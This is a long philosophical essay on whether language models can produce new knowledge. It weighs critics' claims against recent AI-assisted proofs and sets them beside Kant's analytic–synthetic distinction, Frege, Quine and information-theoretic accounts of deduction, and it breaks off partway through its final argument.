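# Do language models only return stored human knowledge? Recall, Kant's synthetic judgement and tests of novelty

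## What is meant by saying that a language model only returns stored human knowledge?

A language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is a neural network trained to predict text. It answers a question by generating one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote, and many critics conclude that they can only return what people already knew, perhaps reworded or rearranged. Some borrow Kant's terms and say that models make analytic judgements, which spell out what a concept already contains, but never synthetic ones, which add to it.

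Some versions of the claim are much stronger than others. The journalist Heidi N. Moore wrote that AI "can only mix information that has already been found", in a post that had 1.1 million views when Harper replied to it in *I Downloaded the AI Murder Code*. The AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and colleagues wrote in 2023 that with AI "nothing new is truly created", a line that Loughborough University reproduces on its blog. Sarkar (2023) describes critics who regard the output as randomised plagiarism, remix or collage. Much of the disagreement is about the word "new", which may refer to a sentence, a truth or a concept. A model could easily produce something new in one of these senses but not in another.

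### From text to weights to answers

Training starts with a very large collection of text. For its model Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) gives a figure of more than ten trillion tokens, among them software code, mathematical data, prose in many languages and synthetic text. ("Synthetic" here means machine-made and has nothing to do with Kant.) The network then gets one task over and over: given the tokens so far, assign a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplied together, these probabilities give the probability of a whole text:

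P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the weights, the numbers inside the network, to make the texts in the training data as probable as possible, which statisticians call fitting by maximum likelihood. At each token, the training program computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually followed. For the last word of "The smallest prime number is two", the penalty is about 0.1 if the network gave "two" a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if it gave 0.01. The program then works back through the network's layers and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty.

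After training, the text itself is gone, except for passages the network has memorised, and only the weights remain. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi call the result a coarse-graining, a summary that keeps the main patterns and drops most of the detail. They warn that training for good average performance comes at the expense of performance in rare situations, including "anything genuinely novel".

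To produce an answer, a program runs the prompt through the network and obtains a probability for each possible next token. It draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The weights stay fixed throughout. Companies usually put a system prompt before the user's question, with instructions about the role to play and the tools to use; Harper mentions a leaked one for Claude that ran to 10,000 words. A prompt can also contain material that was in no training data. In *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, the programmer Sean Goedecke says that a model's comments on his unpublished draft are bound to be new, because nobody else has read it, though he considers this kind of novelty trivial.

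Training on feedback complicates the phrase "stored human knowledge". The model generates answers, people or automatic checks score them, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Shalizi (2025) notes in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* that such training aims at a different distribution of text from that of the original collection. When a program checks the answer to a mathematical problem, the score shows which of the model's own attempts worked, and nobody needs to have written that down before.

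A model can also use tools to search the web, run code and read the results. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos 5 spent more than a week on genomics with only high-level human input. It assembled data on millions of cells from 138 animal species, then designed and trained a separate model to identify cells that play the same role in distantly related animals. Human laboratories made the measurements, but the data could contain a pattern that nobody knew about.

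### The comparison with a cache

A language model can be compared to a cache, which stores results a computer has already worked out so that the computer can return them without repeating the work. In this comparison, people did the original thinking, such as proving a theorem or finding a bug, and wrote down the results. Training stored those results, and a user can now retrieve them with a prompt. For example, a model asked why there is no largest prime number will give Euclid's argument, which is some 2,300 years old and which neither the model nor the user has to rediscover.

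An ordinary cache, though, returns exactly what somebody put in, and reports a miss when it holds nothing under a given key. A language model never reports a miss. Shalizi attributes this to smoothing, in which parts of the network treat contexts that look different as similar and give them similar continuations. A model can therefore respond sensibly to a prompt that never occurred in training. For the same reason, it can give a fluent but wrong answer, or a correct one that nobody put in.

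If "it only returns what people wrote" is a claim about sentences, it is false for nearly any answer of some length. Suppose only ten next tokens would be reasonable at each step of a passage. Twenty tokens then allow 10²⁰ different continuations, which is ten million times the number of tokens in a collection of ten trillion.

The comparison is also incomplete because people store methods in writing as well as results. Anyone who has learned long multiplication has "cached" a procedure that people invented centuries ago, and can use it to find products that nobody has ever computed. If a model's weights hold procedures too, and the model can write out intermediate steps and read them back as input, then it could produce results that nobody knew before, even if everything in it came from people.

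### Five levels of novelty

A language model's possible outputs can be ordered from least new to most new, and prime numbers can provide an example of each. A prime is a whole number above one that is divisible only by one and itself.

1. **A copied passage.** The model reproduces a sentence from Thomas Heath's English translation of Euclid: "Prime numbers are more than any assigned multitude of prime numbers."
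2. **A recalled fact.** It states in fresh wording that the primes never run out.
3. **A new combination or short inference.** Somebody with 7,919 square tiles asks whether they will fill a rectangle several tiles wide. They won't, since 7,919 is prime and the tiles fit only in a single row. Tables of primes contain the number, but presumably nobody has written about these tiles.
4. **A new truth that takes long search or proof.** The Riemann hypothesis, put forward in 1859, concerns the way the primes are spread among the other numbers. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, released a proof that he had made with Claude. The organisations behind the proof checker Lean and its library of mathematics confirmed it, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.
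5. **A new concept.** Here the example is the idea of a prime number itself, for people who could multiply but had never singled such numbers out. Riemann's approach to the primes through a function of complex numbers is a later case.

The order is rough, since coining a term for a minor kind of error is easier than proving a hard theorem. The fifth level must therefore be limited to concepts that let people ask or answer questions they could not before.

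Of the items on this list, "randomised plagiarism" allows only recalled facts, so the tiles are enough to refute it. They also refute Gebru and colleagues' sentence, taken literally. Moore's sentence is harder to judge because it depends on what "mix" covers. If mixing includes drawing a conclusion from two known facts, then Moore has allowed new truths. A broad enough sense of "mix" would include even the Riemann proof, since a theorem follows from axioms that people already had, but then "only" would exclude nothing.

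### Gaps between known facts

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, made a more careful case in *The Einstein AI model* in March 2025. He was answering Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who had predicted that AI would fit a century of discoveries into five or ten years. Wolf instead expected "a country of yes-men on servers".

Wolf argues from his own career. He was a straight-A student who could guess exam questions beforehand, but as a doctoral student he found that he was a mediocre researcher, unable to invent anything that wasn't already in a book. He thinks models are similar, because they have all of humanity's knowledge in memory but had not, when he wrote, produced new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts. He calls what they do "manifold filling". A manifold is a surface with any number of dimensions. Known facts are like points on this surface,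 and the model fills in the points between them without ever leaving it. Wolf thinks a breakthrough goes against the data. Copernicus proposed that the earth was not at the centre of the universe when every authority placed it there. Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using CRISPR, which biologists had regarded as a bacterial immune system, to edit genes.

Wolf's essay contains two positions. In the body he denies that models had made even fruitful new combinations. In a postscript he is "quite convinced" that they will soon find a formal proof more elegant than any by the best mathematicians, but says that this still would not count. He treats Move 37, the surprise move by the Go program AlphaGo in 2016, the same way. He sees it as a top student's answer to a question set by the rules of Go, whereas an Einstein would have invented Go. So the position he is prepared to defend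 is that models can find new truths but cannot come up with new concepts or questions. Twenty months later his forecast had come half true. The theorem was far bigger than he had asked for, but the proof was not elegant, running to 60,000 pages according to Landymore.

"Filling gaps" is ambiguous for the same reason as "mix". The Riemann hypothesis lay, in a sense, between results mathematicians already had, yet they failed to fill that gap for more than 160 years. Wolf's examples of leaving the surface are also less clear-cut than he suggests, since Aristarchus of Samos proposed a sun-centred system some eighteen centuries before Copernicus. Wolf predicts that we will get yes-men only "if we just continue on current trends". He blames what developers reward and measure, mostly exams with known answers, and does not argue that predicting text makes a new idea impossible.

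### Mechanised tradition

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University and the Santa Fe Institute, is more interested in libraries than in genius. He and three co-authors had already argued that large models, like writing, print and internet search, are technologies that let people use information other people have gathered (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, 2025). Underwood calls this a somewhat more positive response than dismissing the models as "parrots".

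In *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (March 2026), Shalizi sets out the argument in five steps: generative AI is information retrieval and synthesis; it generates by formula; human culture is pretty formulaic too, "and that is OK"; formulas are traditions; and generative AI is therefore "mechanized/prosthetic tradition". As evidence of retrieval, he cites 2023 work by Roger Grosse and colleagues, who estimated how much individual training documents influenced a given response. He includes synthesis because retrieval alone is not enough. In the fuller text of his slides, reprinted by the economist Brad DeLong (DeLong, in *Aware of All Internet Traditions*), Shalizi concedes that a model memorises some of its training data but cannot memorise all of it, and that it "produces stuff it could never have memorized".

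Shalizi thinks this is possible because the model has learned formulas such as templates, tropes, genres and the standard order of a scientific paper. His slides illustrate this with two comments on a model's output. One output was "all wrong about me" but "100% right about a lot of people like me". The other was a description of some R code, which wrongly included a function that most programs of that type use. In both cases the model described a typical member of a class instead of the particular one in question. This fits Shalizi's view well, though two errors can't show that models do nothing else.

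The historian Jacques Barzun provides a broader frame in *The House of Intellect* (1959), which separates intellect from intelligence. Intelligence is live and belongs to an individual, and it dies with that person unless they give it some lasting form. Intellect is the resulting common stock of symbols, habits and chains of reasoning, which anyone can draw on "without the effort of redemonstration". Barzun was not writing about computers, but his description fits a cache well. His example is the alphabet. Inventing it took successive acts of intelligence, but learning it takes no great intelligence, and millions of people who could never have invented it have learned it.

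Shalizi puts language models wholly on the side of intellect. He describes them as an "all-access pass" to Barzun's house, or at least to the part that is online, and doubts that they offer more than the outward forms of the traditions kept there. He denies that they are "original, creative, problem-solving intelligence". In terms of the five levels, he accepts that they can produce new combinations, but his denial rules out new concepts and seems to rule out new truths that take long work.

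The words "problem-solving" have become harder to defend since March 2026. Shalizi could reply that a person was steering, and that methods of proof are themselves part of intellect. The second reply concedes a good deal, because stored forms can produce results that were not stored. In a passage that Shalizi quotes in his 2025 essay, Barzun calls the alphabet "a device of limitless and therefore 'free' application", because its few fixed letters combine in millions of ways. If a machine can use the formulas of mathematics to answer a question that people had left open, then the distinction between intellect and intelligence still describes where the formulas came from, but it no longer predicts what the machine can find out. Shalizi left this possibility open in 2025. He wrote that markets and scientific disciplines achieve things beyond any single mind, and that if large models do so too,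 he had no idea what those feats might be, but "Maybe we'll find out."

### From new knowledge to new concepts

The blogger Andy Masley thinks the popular version of the claim is easy to refute. In *AI can obviously create new knowledge*, Masley (2025) starts from a traditional definition of knowledge as justified true belief and asks whether AI can give somebody a justified true belief that nobody has held before. He asked Claude how many pieces of avocado toast, at Washington, DC restaurant prices, would pay for renovating the city's Union Station. Claude answered roughly half a billion and gave sources for its premises. The conclusion follows from those premises, and very likely no one had believed it before.

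Masley admits that two Google searches and a division would have produced the toast estimate just as well. It is a short inference, like the one about the tiles, and it isn't evidence about how models do on hard problems. But it is a counterexample to the claim "AI cannot create new knowledge" as people usually word it, so they have to say more precisely what they mean. Masley guesses that they mean new concepts. Training rewarded models for keeping to existing human concepts and penalized departures, and he finds it hard to imagine a model inventing negative numbers if nothing in its training data had implied that such numbers exist. A reader commented on his post that people hardly invented them all at once either, since the idea developed in pieces over a long time and its origins are unclear.

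That reply is a special case of a more general one. According to the structural argument, a model picks likely tokens based on tokens it has seen, so at best it can reshuffle old ideas. Goedecke answers that people also build their ideas out of what they have read and lived through, and that if this ruled out new ideas, inspiration would have to be supernatural. He is right that the structural argument would rule out new ideas in people too. But his answer leaves open the factual question of why models that knew so much had discovered so little by the time he wrote, a question he credits to Dwarkesh Patel's podcast.

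Since the proofs of autumn 2026, critics have mostly argued about concepts, questions and how much of the work people did. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus calls the Riemann result "truly, genuinely amazing". Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, adds that he has heard of no new techniques or concepts in it and that Alpöge guided the work over months. He also says it relied on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics built by hundreds of people or more. The reliance on mathlib is probably the best argument for the cache comparison, because mathlib is plainly cached knowledge and is outside the model. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, object that such proofs give people no understanding. Their objection concerns the value of a new truth to us much more than whether it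 is new.

It is also hard to tell so far whether the new proofs contain new concepts. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of efficient computation, together with hundreds of other results. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, wrote a day later that people had understood almost none of these proofs yet. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof of the conjecture for years, found much of this one unclear and compared it to the writing of someone on psychedelics. A new concept in such a text could go unrecognised for some time. The Riemann proof is no easier to read, so the fact that Marcus has heard of no new concept in it is weak evidence so far. New questions also take time to assess. A colleague told the mathematician Olle Häggström that AI lacks creativity because no AI has come up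 with a question on a par with the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, answers that a mathematical question takes years to gain such standing, while models have been capable of independent research-level mathematics for less than a year. The lack of a famous machine-made question is therefore, for now, only weak evidence that AI lacks creativity.

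The claim is therefore easiest to defend if it is limited to concepts. A defender can accept that models can produce sentences nobody wrote and truths nobody knew, but maintain that people supplied the concepts and methods the models work with, and nearly always the question too. The defender can add that no model has yet clearly introduced a concept comparable to the negative number without its training data having prepared the way. This is a claim about the record up to December 2026, and a single clear case would refute it. To show that models can never introduce such a concept, a defender would need an argument that does not apply equally to people.

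## What did Kant mean by analytic and synthetic judgements?

Critics who say that language models make only analytic judgements take the term from Immanuel Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised 1787). Kant wanted to find out whether metaphysics could be a science, that is, whether people can learn anything about the world by thought alone. To do this, he had to separate thinking that only clarifies a concept from thinking that adds something to it. His distinction concerns what a judgement's truth depends on, not whether somebody already knew it.

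### Containment and contradiction

Kant's distinction applies to judgements that connect a subject with a predicate. A judgement is analytic if the concept of the subject already contains the predicate, even if only in a confused way, and synthetic if the predicate lies outside that concept. His examples are about bodies, meaning physical objects. "All bodies are extended" (they take up space) is analytic, because anyone who thinks of a body already thinks of it as taking up space. "All bodies are heavy" is synthetic, because we can think of a body without thinking of weight. We add weight to the concept because we have always found it together with extension, shape and impenetrability.

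In Paul Guyer and Allen Wood's translation, Kant also calls analytic judgements "judgments of clarification" and synthetic judgements "judgments of amplification". The first kind breaks a concept into parts it already contained, while the second adds something that analysing the concept could not have revealed.

Kant tests whether a judgement is analytic by asking whether denying it produces a contradiction. "This body takes up no space" contradicts itself, because taking up space is part of what "body" means. "This body weighs nothing" may well be false, but it contains no contradiction, and we would have to weigh the body to find out.

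A judgement is analytic only if its denial contradicts the subject concept alone, without help from any further premise. Suppose we accept that all bodies are heavy and that this stone is a body. We would then contradict ourselves by denying that the stone is heavy, but that does not make "this stone is heavy" analytic. Kant points out that a synthetic proposition can follow from another synthetic proposition by the principle of contradiction. A thinker who only drew valid conclusions could therefore still arrive at synthetic judgements, as long as some of the premises were synthetic.

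The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argues in *Kant's Analytic* that the same sentence can be analytic on one reading and not on another. "What a man does voluntarily is always what he wants to do" is true by definition if "want" covers every motive a person can act on. If "want" means something like "feel a desire for", the sentence is false, because people go to the dentist voluntarily without feeling a desire to. Bennett complains that Kant treats sentences like golf clubs, which are either left-handed or right-handed, when some are more like tennis racquets, which can be held in either hand. So we have to settle what the words mean before we can ask whether the judgement is analytic.

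### Why one of the four cells is empty

Kant combines this distinction with a second one. A judgement is a priori if we can justify it without appeal to experience, and a posteriori if we cannot. Kant would not count as a priori a man's knowledge that his house will fall if he digs away its foundations. The man need not wait to see it fall, but he had to learn from experience that bodies are heavy and fall when nothing holds them up. We can recognise an a priori judgement by its necessity and its universality without exception. We can learn from observation that something is so, and that it has been so in every case up to now, but not that it must be so.

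Two distinctions give four possible combinations:

| | A priori | A posteriori |
|---|---|---|
| **Analytic** | All bodies are extended. Gold is a yellow metal. | (empty) |
| **Synthetic** | 7 + 5 = 12. Everything that happens has a cause. | All bodies are heavy. |

An analytic a posteriori judgement would have a predicate that was already part of the subject concept, but we could justify it only by experience. Kant thinks this is impossible and writes that "it would be absurd to found an analytic judgment on experience", because whoever has the concept already has everything needed to check the judgement. Someone could interview a thousand bachelors and report that none of them is married, but the interviews would add nothing to our justification for judging that bachelors are unmarried.

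This holds even when the concept came from experience. Kant's example in the *Prolegomena*, his shorter account of the ideas in the *Critique*, is "Gold is a yellow metal". People learned about gold by looking at it, but somebody whose concept of gold is that of a yellow metal can make this judgement without looking at any more of it. Chemists now define gold by the 79 protons in its nucleus, so for them the same sentence is synthetic, because the definition doesn't include gold's colour and they have to learn it from observation.

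Kant cared most about synthetic a priori judgements, such as "everything that happens has a cause". The concept of something that happens includes the thought that a time came before it, but not the thought of a cause. We have to add the cause, yet we hold that the principle has no exceptions, which we could not have learned from any number of observed cases. Kant writes X for whatever allows us to connect a subject with a predicate outside it. In "all bodies are heavy", X is experience. In the principle about causes, X must be something else, and the "proper problem of pure reason" is to say what. Very roughly, his answer is that space, time and causality belong to the way human minds take in and order whatever they perceive, so we can know some things about anything we experience before we experience it.

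Bennett does not believe that synthetic a priori judgements exist. A judgement is a priori only if it is impossible for experience to refute it, and "impossible" must mean more than contrary to everything we have found out about how the world works. If the judgement is also synthetic, the impossibility cannot come from the meanings of the words. Bennett cannot find a sense of "impossible" that meets both conditions. The history of physics gives this doubt some support. One of Kant's examples was the principle that the quantity of matter never changes, which physicists have given up in that form because matter can turn into radiation.

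### Seven plus five

Arithmetic looks like a better case for Kant, since nobody expects an experiment to refute 7 + 5 = 12. Kant holds that this judgement is synthetic, although it looks analytic and he says everyone before him thought it was. He argues that the concept "the sum of 7 and 5" contains the thought of uniting the two numbers in a single number, but not the thought of which number that is, so we will not find 12 in the concept however long we analyse it.

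To find the sum, we also need intuition, which Kant defines as the direct presentation of a particular object, in perception or in imagination. A concept, by contrast, is general and can apply to many objects. We start from 7 and count on the five fingers of one hand, or five dots on paper, one at a time: 8, 9, 10, 11, 12. Kant thinks the point is even clearer with larger numbers. Anybody can understand the expression 48,271 + 36,958, but hardly anybody can tell that it makes 85,229 without working it out.

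The large numbers certainly show that the answer is not obvious. It is less clear that they show the answer is not contained in the question, because there is a way to get to 12 without fingers. Define each number as the one before it plus one, so that 2 is 1 + 1, 8 is 7 + 1 and so on. Then add a single rule about addition:

a + (b + 1) = (a + b) + 1

The sum follows in five steps:

- 7 + 1 = 8, by the definition of 8
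- 7 + 2 = 7 + (1 + 1) = (7 + 1) + 1 = 8 + 1 = 9
- 7 + 3 = (7 + 2) + 1 = 9 + 1 = 10
- 7 + 4 = (7 + 3) + 1 = 10 + 1 = 11
- 7 + 5 = (7 + 4) + 1 = 11 + 1 = 12

Whether "7 + 5 = 12" is analytic now depends on why we accept the rule. If the rule is just part of what "plus" means, then the concepts did contain 12, though it takes five steps to derive it. If we accept the rule only because we can picture a heap of units and see that regrouping them makes no difference, then the proof still relies on what Kant called intuition.

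Kant's text does not settle how much a concept contains. In his discussion of mathematical judgements, he says that a concept contains only what we actually think in it, even if obscurely. By that standard, the concept of the sum of 7 and 5 does not contain 12. But Bennett quotes another passage, in which Kant says that the ordinary concept of right contains everything that "the subtlest speculation" can develop out of it, although we are not conscious of all this when we use it. If the same is true of the sum of 7 and 5, that concept may well contain 12. Bennett thinks this wider reading is closer to Kant's considered aims. Kant nowhere gives theoretical weight to the difference between a short investigation of meanings and a long one, and a long one can start from plain definitions and end with a result that nobody would have guessed. Bennett concludes that the wider reading leaves no room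 for "an equation of the analytic with the trivial".

### Frege's seeds

The German mathematician Gottlob Frege made the wider reading precise in *The Foundations of Arithmetic* (1884). He classified a truth by tracing its proof back to its starting points. The truth is analytic if these are only definitions and general laws of logic, and synthetic if the proof needs something that belongs to a special field, such as an axiom about space. By this standard, Frege held that geometry is synthetic, as Kant had said, but that arithmetic is analytic.

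Bar-Elli (2014), in *Three Kantian Strands in Frege's View of Arithmetic*, explains that Frege did not simply contradict Kant about arithmetic, because they classified judgements differently. Kant, on the usual interpretation, classified them by their content, and Frege by their justification. Frege accepted that arithmetic extends our knowledge and that it is synthetic in Kant's sense. He rejected the inference that a judgement is uninformative because it is analytic.

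Frege gives his reason in section 88. Kant thought of a definition as a list of features, as when we define a human being as a rational animal, and we can only take out of a list what we put into it. Frege replies that the fruitful definitions in mathematics, such as that of a continuous function, draw new boundaries instead of listing features, and nobody can tell at a glance what will follow from them. He says the conclusions are in the definitions as plants are in their seeds, not as beams are in a house.

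Frege's example was a theorem about series that he had proved in 1879. Suppose each person who receives a certain letter has one fixed person to pass it on to. If Mary and Yusuf both come after Xenia in the chain, then Mary comes before Yusuf, Yusuf comes before Mary, or they are the same person. We seem to see this by picturing the chain, so it seems to require what Kant called intuition. Frege derived it without any picture, from four definitions and the laws of logic. One of the definitions states in purely logical terms what it means for one thing to follow another in a series, which is difficult to do.

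Frege's larger project went badly, because in 1902 Bertrand Russell found that a law Frege had since added to his system led to a contradiction. The theorem about series did not depend on that law, so the example still holds. Kant could have made a different objection, as MacFarlane (2002) notes in *Frege, Kant, and the Logic in Logicism*. The logic Kant knew could not handle statements that nest "every" and "some", such as "between every two points there is a third". Frege's could, and Kant might have said that it was therefore not really logic but a kind of abstract combinatorics, which we understand only with the help of intuition. That would make the theorem synthetic again. Even so, Frege got from the definitions to the theorem by rules that anyone can check, and people learned something from the theorem that they had not seen in the definitions.

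### What it costs to draw a conclusion

Frege's seeds are a metaphor, like Kant's containment, and they leave open how much a deduction adds. The usual way of measuring information gives an awkward answer. In the middle of the twentieth century, the philosophers Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel proposed to measure the information in a statement by the possibilities it rules out. In the version that uses logarithms, the information in a statement A is

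inf(A) = −log₂ P(A)

where P(A) is the probability of A. If somebody rolls a die out of sight and reports that the number is even, the report has a probability of one half and carries one bit of information. It follows that the number is not three. But the probability that the number is even and not three is also one half, so the conclusion adds zero bits. The same holds for every valid deduction, because a conclusion can never rule out anything that the premises did not rule out already. By this measure, nobody who knows the axioms of arithmetic learns anything from a proof in number theory. The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the scandal of deduction.

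A small puzzle shows what the measure leaves out. Three boxes stand in a row. The left one is red, the right one is not, and the middle one is under a cloth. Is there a red box directly to the left of a box that isn't red? There is, and we can tell without lifting the cloth. If the middle box is red, it is directly to the left of the right-hand box, which isn't red. If the middle box isn't red, the left-hand box, which is red, is directly to the left of it. The premises already implied the answer, but to see it we had to suppose something we didn't know, work out what followed, and then do the same with its opposite.

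The number of cases grows quickly as more boxes are put under the cloth. Thirty boxes can be red or not red in 2³⁰ ways, which is over a billion and more than a person could check in a lifetime. A shorter argument reaches the same conclusion without checking each case. If we go along the row from the left until we reach the first box that isn't red, the box just before it must be red.

In the 1970s Hintikka responded to the scandal of deduction by distinguishing two kinds of information. Depth information is what a statement carries once we have drawn out all its hidden consequences, and surface information is what it carries when we have drawn them out only to a certain level. Deduction doesn't change depth information but can increase surface information. In the logic of "every" and "some", no mechanical procedure can tell for every statement whether it hides a contradiction, so nobody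 can calculate depth information in general, and in practice we reason with surface information. Hintikka also connected this with Kant. Some proofs introduce new individuals to reason about, as when a geometer draws an extra line across a triangle, and he thought this was what Kant meant by the use of intuition in mathematics.

Marcello D'Agostino and Luciano Floridi objected in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (2009) that Hintikka's measure still assigns no information to deductions that use only "and", "or" and "not", such as the one about the boxes, because a mechanical procedure exists for these. But the procedure may take too long to be useful. Nobody knows a method that is fast for every problem of this kind, and most computer scientists believe there is none. D'Agostino and Floridi therefore grade deductions by their use of "virtual information", which is information that we suppose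 for the sake of argument but do not have. The puzzle with three boxes needs one supposition at a time. Harder problems need suppositions inside other suppositions, and the depth of this nesting is a measure of how hard the deduction is.

The objection that this measures effort rather than information would be right only for a reasoner with unlimited time. For anyone else, having the premises is not the same as having the conclusion, as the RSA cipher shows. Its public key includes a very large number made by multiplying two primes. The number determines the primes by arithmetic alone, but RSA can keep messages secret even when everyone knows the number, because finding the primes from it takes so much work.

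### Quine's circle

Kant and Frege disagree about where to draw the line between analytic and synthetic, but both assume that there is one. Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, denied that anyone had managed to draw it. He objected that Kant's definition covers only statements with a subject and a predicate, and that "containment" is a metaphor. He also rejected the test by contradiction, because we need to know which statements are true by meaning before we can apply it. For example, "married bachelor" is contradictory only if "bachelor" means "unmarried man".

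Quine starts from the statement "No unmarried man is married". This is a truth of logic, because it stays true whatever we take "man" and "married" to mean. "No bachelor is married" is not a truth of logic, but it becomes one if we replace "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man". Analytic truths would then be the truths of logic plus the statements we can turn into truths of logic by swapping synonyms. This would be a good definition if we could say what makes two expressions synonymous.

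A dictionary can't explain what makes two expressions synonyms, because its editors only report that people already use them with the same meaning. We might instead call two expressions synonyms if swapping them never makes a true statement false, setting aside, as Quine does, cases such as "bachelor of arts". But "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may well apply to exactly the same animals. If so, they would pass this test in ordinary statements, even though they clearly differ in meaning. To tell them apart, we need statements with a word like "necessarily". All bachelors are necessarily unmarried, whereas a creature with a heart does not necessarily have a kidney. But "necessarily" here has to mean something like "as an analytic truth", and analyticity is what we were trying to explain. The MIT course notes *Quine's Two Dogmas* list five notions in this circle: analyticity,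 meaning, synonymy, substitutability and necessity.

Paul Grice and Peter Strawson answered in 1956 that a circle of definitions does not show that there is nothing to define. If someone told us that a neighbour's three-year-old understands Russell's theory of types, we wouldn't believe it, but if they told us that the child is an adult, we wouldn't know what they meant. People agree about such cases, even new ones, which would be odd if they were responding to no difference. This seems right to me for clear cases, but it does not give us a sharp line between analytic and synthetic judgements, and examples like gold suggest that there isn't one.

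Quine's circle is also less of a problem for Frege than for Kant. Quine says that the main difficulty lies with synonyms, not with the truths of logic, and he makes an exception for words introduced purely as abbreviations, whose synonymy he finds perfectly clear. A proof that uses only logic and such abbreviations therefore avoids the circle. Judgements in ordinary words, such as "all bodies are extended", are the most exposed to it. Later in the same paper, Quine argues that we could in principle revise any statement in the light of experience, even a law of logic, but that is a separate argument and has nothing to do with how much we learn from a deduction.

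### Knowledge from concepts alone

Kant thought more highly of analysis than the phrase "merely analytic" suggests. He says that a large part of reason's work, perhaps the largest, is analysing concepts we already have. This gives us "a multitude of cognitions", in Guyer and Wood's translation, which we treasure as if they were new insights, although only their form is new.

The word "cognitions" is puzzling here because it is a technical term for Kant. He says in a famous passage that cognition requires both intuitions and concepts, but analysis does not require intuitions. Most commentators have either ignored his use of the word here or dismissed it as loose talk. Yuen (2024), in *Analytic Cognition in Kant*, argues that Kant meant it. Yuen finds similar remarks elsewhere in the *Critique*, in the *Prolegomena* and in the lectures on logic, and derives three conditions from them. A person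 has an analytic cognition if they can pick out a single feature of a concept, combine that feature with the concept, and are conscious that the principle of contradiction decides whether the combination is correct. For example, someone who picks out "yellow" from the concept "yellow metal" and considers it apart from "metal" has met the first condition.

Yuen responds to the famous passage by pointing out that when Kant demands an intuition, he is usually talking about the cognition of objects. Analysis gives us cognition from concepts, which can support knowledge of what a concept contains. Yuen's evidence is scattered, and he admits that Kant never treated the subject systematically, so the three conditions are partly a reconstruction. But they fit an example from Kant's lectures. To explain virtue, Kant said, we have to state what we all think under that concept and not make something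 up, and he listed parts such as a readiness to act lawfully and control over one's inclinations. A person can use the word "virtue" correctly for years without ever having listed these parts.

So even on the narrowest reading of Kant, analysis can give people knowledge that they could not have put into words before. On Frege's reading, it can give them theorems that nobody had thought of. Whether a truth is analytic depends on what makes it true, not on whether anyone already knows it. "Bodies are heavy" is a synthetic judgement, although everyone knew it before there was philosophy. Frege's theorem about series is analytic by his definition, but it was not proved until 1879.

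## Does Kant's distinction show that models cannot extend knowledge?

Critics who apply Kant's terms to language models seldom set out their argument step by step. To conclude that models cannot extend knowledge, they would need something like this:

1. The training data and the prompt fix a model's output.
2. Whatever the data and the prompt fix, they already contain.
3. Whatever they already contain is analytic.
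4. Analytic judgements do not extend knowledge.

The first premise is close to the truth. The argument fails because "contain" means one thing in the second premise and another in the third.

### What data fix and what they contain

Even the first premise is false if taken strictly. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the texts in a random order, so the same data can yild different models, and the program that generates an answer also draws its tokens at random. A critic can fairly reply that randomness teaches nobody anything about the world. Feedback and tools matter more, since a proof checker's score or a laboratory reading may be something that nobody had written down before. The critic can save the premise by counting these results as data too, but then the data include more than what people already knew.

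The second premise has a theorem behind it. In information theory, the entropy H(X) of a random source X is the number of bits it takes, on average, to communicate its outcome. For any fixed procedure f,

H(f(X)) ≤ H(X)

so running a program on data never adds information to them. This is the scandal of deduction again, applied to computers. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out how odd the consequences are. The game-playing program AlphaZero started from the rules alone and became better than any person by playing against itself. The rules and the training method are both short, so by the usual measures AlphaZero learned next to nothing.

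Their explanation is that these measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power. A pseudorandom generator, for example, stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can tell from coin tosses. If the seed has 128 bits and the string a million, the string still has at most 128 bits of entropy, because somebody with unlimited time could try every seed. For an observer who can run only fast programs, Finzi and colleagues prove that it carries close to a million. (The proof assumes that such generators exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.)

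Random bits are not knowledge, so Finzi and colleagues also measure how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. In one experiment they used a row of 64 cells, each on or off, in which a cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict from the starting row what the row would look like 48 steps later. Under one rule the patterns were periodic and the models quickly learned to predict them. Under another the outcome looked random and the models found no structure in it. Under a third the models improved slowly and learned a great deal of structure. In all three cases the starting row completely determined the outcome, so we can't tell much about whether an outcome contains anything to discover, or how hard it would be to find, just from knowing that the data determine it.

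Another of their experiments bears on the idea that a model can at best match whatever produced its data. They introduce it with a remark about murder mysteries by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A reader who can predict the murderer's name must have worked it out from the clues, but the author may have chosen the murderer first and then planted the clues. In the experiment, a program made up a table of probabilities for which of eight symbols comes next, given the current one. It printed part of the table, then used the full table to generate 512 symbols. To predict the symbols well, a model had to use the printed part and estimate the hidden part from the symbols so far. Judging by their final error, the trained models learned to do both, although the program never estimated anything. The data were artificial and people already know the method well, so this is not evidence of new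 concepts. But it does show that training can produce a skill that was not used to make the data.

A critic could still save the second premise by defining "contain" as "fix". The premise would then be true by definition, and the whole argument would depend on the third premise.

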